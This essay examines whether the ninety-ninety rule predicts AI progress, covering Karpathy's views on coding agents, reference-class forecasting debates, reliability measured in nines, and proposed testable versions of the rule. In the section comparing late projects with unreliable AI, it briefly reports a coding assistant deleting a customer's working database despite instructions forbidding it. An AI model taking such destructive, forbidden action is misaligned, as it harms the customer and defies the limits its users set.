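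Andrej Karpathy's view of coding agents changed within about two months. In November he was writing roughly 80 percent of his code by hand and leaving the rest to agents, and in December the proportions reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His example was a dashboard for analyzing video, which an agent built in 30 minutes and which would have taken him a weekend three months earlier (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, 2026). In a later talk, he said he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the agent (quoted in Dubach, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*).

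This doesn't refute the forecast, since only about 14 months of the decade have passed and coding is only part of what an employee does. In January Karpathy was still telling people to watch agents "like a hawk" on code that matters, because they make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking. But one of his reasons for expecting a decade mostly no longer applies, so ten years now looks too long, at least for programming. The rule is partly responsible, because the march of nines describes engineers gradually improving one system, whereas coding agents improved suddenly when new models replaced the old ones.

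Some of the remaining work may have moved to the people who check the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that a study in October 2026 found that coding agents produce more code but not more finished software, because human review can't keep up. This probably fits Cargill's ninety-ninety rule, since the code is written but the product still isn't ready.

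### Where the rule helped and where it misled

| Forecast | Type of task | Result | Allowed for a long last stretch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, 2015: no need for a driving test in 2019 | Physical | Too early | No |
| Executives, 2017: 18 forecasts due by 2025 | Physical | Too early | No |
| Musk, 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin by year-end | Physical | Too early | No |
| Brooks, 2018: taxis in 50 cities, not before 2028 | Physical | Probably right | Yes |
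| Brooks, 2018: delivery and care robots, not before 2028 | Physical | Almost certainly right | Yes |
| Brooks, 2018: taxis with free choice of stops, not before 2032 | Physical | Too late, though he disagrees | Yes |
| Tournament, 2022: carbon capture in 2024 | Physical | Too optimistic | No sign of it |
| Hofstadter, 1979: computer chess champion over ten years away | Digital | Right | Yes |
| Contest, 2021: 12.7 percent on MATH in 2022 | Digital | Too pessimistic | No sign of it |
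| Tournament, 2022: olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely | Digital | Too pessimistic | No sign of it |
| Karpathy, 2025: a decade of agents | Digital | Open, but looks too late | Yes |

For physical products, forecasters who expected the last part of the work to take a long time were much more accurate than those who didn't. For digital tasks, cautious forecasters mostly predicted dates that were too late, but only Hofstadter and Karpathy reasoned as the rule suggests, and Hofstadter's estimate for chess was right. There is therefore fair evidence that ignoring the rule is a mistake for machines that can hurt people, but only thin evidence that following it is a mistake for software.

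AI may have beaten the forecasts in mathematics and programming because mistakes there often do little harm, a person or program can usually check the answer, and a new general model can replace an old one overnight. The first two can't be enough by themselves, because chess has both and still took far longer than researchers first expected. Recognizing altered pictures also has both, and progress on it was slower than forecast.

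The arrival of a much better general model fits the cases better, since it explains the jump on MATH and the change in Karpathy's work. It isn't enough by itself either, because deep learning transformed self-driving cars in the 2010s and Waymo still needed years of testing afterwards, as a car's mistakes can kill. Plausibly, the rule misleads when a better model arrives in a field where people can safely use it straight away and correct its errors. That explanation is based on the same few cases it is meant to explain, so it needs testing on new ones.

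The table's 11 rows provide far fewer than 11 independent tests, because five are about driverless taxis or cars, three come from Brooks and two come from the same tournament. The table may also overrepresent failures, since people tend to remember forecasts that failed spectacularly, and Brooks reprints the executives' list to show how strong the hype was.

A fairer sample would include every forecast someone made, not just the famous ones. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the following year and later grades all of them. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Brooks's successes should also be compared with those of a simple method that requires no expertise. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that always predicted no change, partly because many of the questions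 were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

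## Whether late software projects are a fair comparison, and what would prove the rule wrong

Anyone who predicts from past cases has to decide which cases count as similar, and the choice can greatly change the forecast. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In the 19th century, the logician John Venn discussed the case of John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Smith belongs to many classes, and an insurer estimating his chance of living to 61 would get very different answers from the records of 50-year-old Englishmen and those of people with tuberculosis.

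Hans Reichenbach, a 20th-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This works if one class lies inside another, but often two classes only overlap. For example, a new warehouse robot is both an industrial machine and a product that runs on a neural network. There may be good records for each class and almost none for machines that belong to both.

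The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise under other definitions of probability as well as the frequency definition, to which people often think it is limited. One of the others defines a probability as a person's degree of belief, so a forecaster who calls her number a personal opinion still has to decide which similarities matter.

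Even an ordinary software company can find this hard. Halfspace's *I wanted to care about software estimation* (2020) describes one employee's attempt to start reference class forecasting at work. The employee expected people to recognize similar projects easily, since few software jobs are truly new. But colleagues asked whether to count calendar time or engineer-months, and what to do about abandoned projects. Some didn't want to record predictions, and the company never started using the method.

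### The argument over the outside view

Forecasters of AI have argued for two decades about how closely past cases must resemble the one being forecast. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list discussion from October 2005, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether people overestimate how fast technology will change because they imagine how an innovation will happen instead of checking how long similar ones took. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, answered that an outside view, or a forecast based on past cases, needs cases that are almost interchangeable with the new one, and that the arrival of AI has none.

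Hanson thought looser comparisons could still help. For example, someone could collect predictions of events that the forecasters called unprecedented and count how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of the result when he chose those predictions as the comparison. A real outside view, he said, is something you can look up, such as what happened the last dozen times people tried nearly the same thing.

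Hanson made a looser comparison in 2008. Overcoming Bias' *Outside View of Singularity* counts four times growth sped up sharply: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He inferred from their timing that another was perhaps overdue, and that the economy might then double every week to month. He also predicted that people would make excuses for ignoring the record, as they had when they said the old rules didn't apply to dotcom companies.

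In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for homework. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually did. He compared each new essay to another ball drawn from the same barrel. AI has no comparable set of past cases, so people liken it to the industrial revolution, the origin of life or failed prophecies of a new world, and get different forecasts. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". He objected mainly to people citing a reference class as a reason to stop considering other arguments. Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent years engaging with Yudkowsky's other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion.

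Hanson's own forecasts show how much the choice of reference class matters. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he put human-level AI at least a century away. He compared the current AI boom with earlier ones, in which people had also pointed to impressive demos, and with locomotives, whose best performance improved mostly in small steps. His 2008 forecast was about a slightly different event, but it also concerned AI, and the class he used then suggested that the event might be overdue. Given what AI has learned to do since 2019, a century now looks much too long.

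Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the phrase "outside view". *Taboo "Outside View"* lists what he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and dismissing whatever sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he worried that people were giving the other methods credit that only reference classes deserved. When a critic replied that asking people what they mean would be enough, Kokotajlo called that sensible but still recommended dropping the phrase.

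One of Kokotajlo's examples is a forecaster who doubles an estimate because things generally take longer than people expect, while admitting that she should look for data. Most people apply the ninety-ninety rule this way, and he would call it correcting for bias by intuition. An argument from self-driving cars alone is an analogy, which he describes as a reference class with fewer cases and weaker similarities. Both methods have some value, but they lack the evidence that supports reference class forecasting.

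Luke Muehlhauser suggested a compromise in *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), in which a forecaster uses several reference classes, gives more weight to the more relevant ones, and then adjusts for what she knows about how the thing she is forecasting works. He pointed out that relying on a steady record alone can mislead. The speed of individual computer processors rose for decades, through several changes of technology, but stopped rising in 2004 because of power use and heat.

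A researcher working with Muehlhauser later checked the industry's own reports and found that the industry had warned of a possible "Red Brick Wall" at about the right time, but had also kept setting targets for much faster chips until 2005. Engineers who understood the mechanism knew that the trend might break, but apparently not that it would. The per-nine claim carries the same risk, because the equal work that past nines took is good evidence about the next one only if the causes of failure stay the same.

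### What late projects and unreliable AI have in common

The best reason to compare late software projects with unreliable AI is that in both cases people count work as finished before they have found its faults. In the chip projects that Ford and Sterman studied, prototype tests exposed faults in designs that had counted as complete. An AI agent can likewise pass its maker's tests and fail in use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a customer's working database despite instructions forbidding it.

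Testing also tends to come too late in both cases, because rare failures appear only after a lot of use. In their interview, Patel suggested that human drivers make a mistake about once every seven years, and that a coding agent would do that much work much sooner. A thousand agents working at a human pace would do seven years of work in about two and a half days. Karpathy agreed, and added that software in general covers far more kinds of work than driving does. Even if each agent made only one serious mistake per seven years of work, a company running a thousand of them should expect more than two serious mistakes a week.

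Large software projects often run into trouble when engineers connect the parts, and an AI agent has to work with databases, other programs and customers who phrase things differently. Rabanser and colleagues tested how 15 models handled such conditions in customer service and general assistant tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent. Most models coped well with the failures and new formats. Rewording caused more trouble, although the newest models generally did somewhat better. These results support the comparison only in part, because the agents handled the technical problems well. The researchers caution that real workplaces change in ways they didn't test.

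The people who build software and AI are also similar. Nothing in the experiments on the planning fallacy suggests that engineers become less optimistic when they build robots. After the engineering is done, both kinds of product also face non-technical obstacles. Waymo has had to deal with laws, insurance questions and people who put traffic cones on its cars, and Karpathy told Patel to expect equivalents in other fields.

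### What project records leave out

Overrun data compare a project's delivery date or cost with its plan, and don't include how often the finished software fails. A payroll system may crash every day whether it was delivered on time or two years late. So even if every software project took exactly 1.8 times as long as planned, a robot maker couldn't use that figure to work out how long it takes to get from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability.

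Someone defending the comparison can answer that hidden faults cause both late delivery and failures in use, so the explanation applies to AI even if the factor of two doesn't. But that factor is the main reason to consult project records, so this answer isn't enough on its own.

Many AI forecasts also aren't tied to a project schedule that could overrun. Karpathy's prediction of a "decade of agents", for example, was an observer's guess that already allowed for delay. The comparison with late software projects works better for launch dates that companies announce for their own products, such as Musk's dates for Tesla's robotaxis.

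Another objection is that a software team improves one product at a time, whereas a new general model can improve thousands at once. Some evidence for this comes from factor analysis, which measures how far results on different tests rise and fall together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 79.4 percent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the single factor's share at 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one number per model predicts its scores well, although some models are strong at coding and weak at vision.

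These are average scores, however, and Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Their result is easy to misread because they try to measure reliability separately from the success rate. For example, they score consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that always succeeds on 60 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time on every task scores 0.04. Both fail 40 percent of the time, so they have the same number of nines.

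The failure rate can therefore be falling fast even when gains on this scale are small. Small gains do show that the remaining failures are still hard to predict, which matters to a company deciding when to trust an agent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but no current model is close to that on realistic tasks.

Patel also pointed out that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car, and Karpathy agreed. The lower cost matters for reliability as well as sales, because it lets total use grow quickly, and engineers need that use to find rare faults.

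### How the forecast changes with the class

Suppose a robot succeeds 90 percent of the time and its maker needs 99.9 percent, which is two more nines. Records of failure rates are a more direct guide to how long that will take than records of late projects, but the failure rate records differ widely.

Aviation is the usual example of a technology that became extremely safe. According to Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. That is a gain of 1.6 nines in about 47 years. Speech recognition improved faster. On a standard set of recorded phone calls, Microsoft researchers' software got about 16 percent of words wrong in 2011 and 5.9 percent in 2016, a gain of 0.44 nines in five years. The table adds three classes from earlier sections.

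| Reference class | Years per nine | Years from 90 to 99.9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of airline passengers | 30 | 60 |
| Speech recognition on phone calls | 11.5 | 23 |
| AI on the MATH problems, 2022 to 2025 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Waymo's serious crashes, averaged since 2009 | 2.3 | 5 |
| AI agents on tasks of a fixed length (projected) | 1 to 1.7 | 2 to 3.3 |

Machine translation doesn't fit in the table because it hardly improved at a steady rate. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating about 60 Russian sentences, and some of the researchers expected to solve the problem within three to five years. Good free translation took about half a century longer, which people who believe the rule can cite as evidence. Doubters can cite 2016, when Google replaced its old system with a neural network and, by its own measure, cut errors by an average of 60 percent, or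 0.4 nines in one release.

Some of these classes are clearly worse matches for the robot than others. Airliners were already very safe in 1968, and they stay in service for decades, so improvements spread slowly. Rabanser and colleagues report that US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a far stricter standard than a warehouse robot needs. Mathematics problems are a poor match because a wrong answer injures nobody. In the speech test, professional transcribers also got about 6 percent of the words wrong, so the software had little room left to improve.

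Waymo seems the closest match, since its cars also move through places full of people and can hurt them. But its figure assumes the project started in 2009 with no nines, and it comes from one unusually well-funded company.

By Yudkowsky's standard, the five classes differ too much to count as one barrel, because the slowest takes about 30 times as long per nine as the fastest. By Hanson's looser standard, they are still useful to the robot maker. None of them implies two nines in less than two years, so a promise to deliver them in six months should come with a good explanation.

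### Why the rule is hard to refute

A claim is testable only if some possible result would contradict it. People who cite the ninety-ninety rule usually leave out three things a test would need.

One thing needed to test the rule is a measurement of the 90 percent. Karpathy, who led the work at Tesla, said of the two or three nines his team gained there, "I don't know what it is". If he can't say how many nines the team gained, nobody else can check whether each nine took the same effort.

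Testing the rule also requires a fixed finish line. When Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy answered that "the end is not near yet", because by self-driving he means a world in which people don't need a driver's license. That is a reasonable definition, and Urmson used much the same one in 2015. But if people choose that definition only after driverless taxis are carrying passengers, no success can count against the rule. AI agents have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds on 90 percent of tasks may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working alone, so people can disagree about whether it is finished or barely started.

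Third, a test of the rule needs a date. Without one, every delay seems to confirm the rule, and a defender can respond to any launch by saying that the hard part comes later. Hofstadter's law has the same flaw to a greater degree, because it says that work always takes longer than expected, even when the estimate allows for the law.

The rule is still useful as a warning. Hanson told AI Impacts that if we don't know how much work a goal requires, we have no good reason to think we are five years away from it rather than halfway there. That is sound advice for someone who has just seen an impressive demo, and it doesn't depend on predicting a date. But anyone who uses the rule only as a warning can't also count failed forecasts as evidence that it is true.

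### Three versions that could fail

Each of the three claims can become a testable prediction. The thresholds below are somewhat arbitrary, but that matters little if people agree on them before seeing the results.

| Claim | What to measure | What the claim predicts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrun | Actual time to launch divided by promised time, for every robot or AI agent whose maker promises in 2027 to launch it for unsupervised use within 18 months | A median ratio between 1.5 and 3 | June 30, 2032 |
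| Last-tenth | Monthly results on a list of acceptance tests that an outsider fixes before each project starts in 2027 | At least half the projects still fail a test at twice the time they took to pass 90 percent | End of 2032 |
| Per-nine | Spending on staff and computing to cut failures from 1,000 in 10,000 new tasks to 100, and then to 10 | For most teams, the second cut costs between half and twice as much as the first | End of 2032 |

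The overrun test includes every announcement, so nobody can pick only the famous failures. A cancelled product counts as having a ratio above 3. The deadline is late enough for even a product promised in December 2027 to reach that ratio. A median below 1.5 would show that the claim is too pessimistic, and a median above 3 would show that it is not pessimistic enough.

In the last-tenth test, each project's deadline depends on how long it takes to pass 90 percent of its tests. If a team gets there after ten months, the claim predicts that it will still be failing some tests at month 20. Running all the tests every month catches finished work that later turns out to be faulty, and setting the list in advance keeps the definition of "finished" from changing. Passing 90 percent of the tests isn't quite the same as doing 90 percent of the work, but two people can agree on whether it has happened.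 Projects that take more than three years to reach 90 percent would not have a result by the end of 2032.

The objection about general models describes one way the claim could fail the per-nine test. If a team switches to a new model from another company and its failures drop tenfold overnight, the second nine takes almost no effort, and the claim that each nine takes about the same effort fails for that team. The claim also fails if the second nine takes ten times as much effort as the first, which would favor the tenfold version that some technologists reported to The Technium. A team that has put more than twice the effort of the first nine into the second without completing it also counts against the claim.

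Like a 99 percent time horizon, this test needs nearly error-free tasks, which are hard to find. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer service benchmark, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Evaluators should also count dangerous failures separately. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an agent could gain a nine of reliability by eliminating trivial mistakes without becoming any safer.

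### How much one result should change a forecast

A single result rarely settles whether the rule holds, but we can calculate how far it should shift someone's view. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 20 percent chance of going from 90 to 99.9 percent reliability within three years under the rule, and a 70 percent chance under a rival view in which new general models produce much of the improvement. The 20 percent figure roughly fits Karpathy's pace at Tesla, at which two nines would take 40 to 60 months.

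The system has a 20 percent chance of succeeding under the rule and a 70 percent chance under the rival view, so success would count 3.5 to 1 against the rule. Failure has an 80 percent chance under the rule and a 30 percent chance under the rival view, so it would count 8 to 3 in the rule's favor.

A forecaster multiplies her starting odds by whichever of these ratios matches the outcome. If she thinks the two views equally likely, her odds on the rule start at 1 to 1. After a success they become 1 to 3.5, a probability of 1/4.5, or 22 percent. After a failure they become 8 to 3, or 73 percent.

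| Confidence in the rule beforehand | After the system succeeds | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 7 percent | 40 percent |
| 50 percent | 22 percent | 73 percent |
| 80 percent | 53 percent | 91 percent |

Someone who strongly believes the rule should still think it slightly more likely to be true than false after one success. A second success, on an independent system, would lower her estimate to 25 percent.

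A wrong prediction counts more heavily against a bolder version of the rule. Rodney Brooks's law, at ten years per nine, might give only a 2 percent chance of gaining two nines in three years. Success would then count 35 to 1 against it, while failure would count only about 3.3 to 1 in its favor, since failure was also the likelier outcome under the milder version.

The ratios from several results can be multiplied only if the results are independent. Two successes, each counting 3.5 to 1 against the rule, would normally combine to 12.25 to 1. But if both products improved because they switched to the same new model, the second success adds little evidence, and the combined ratio should stay close to 3.5 to 1.
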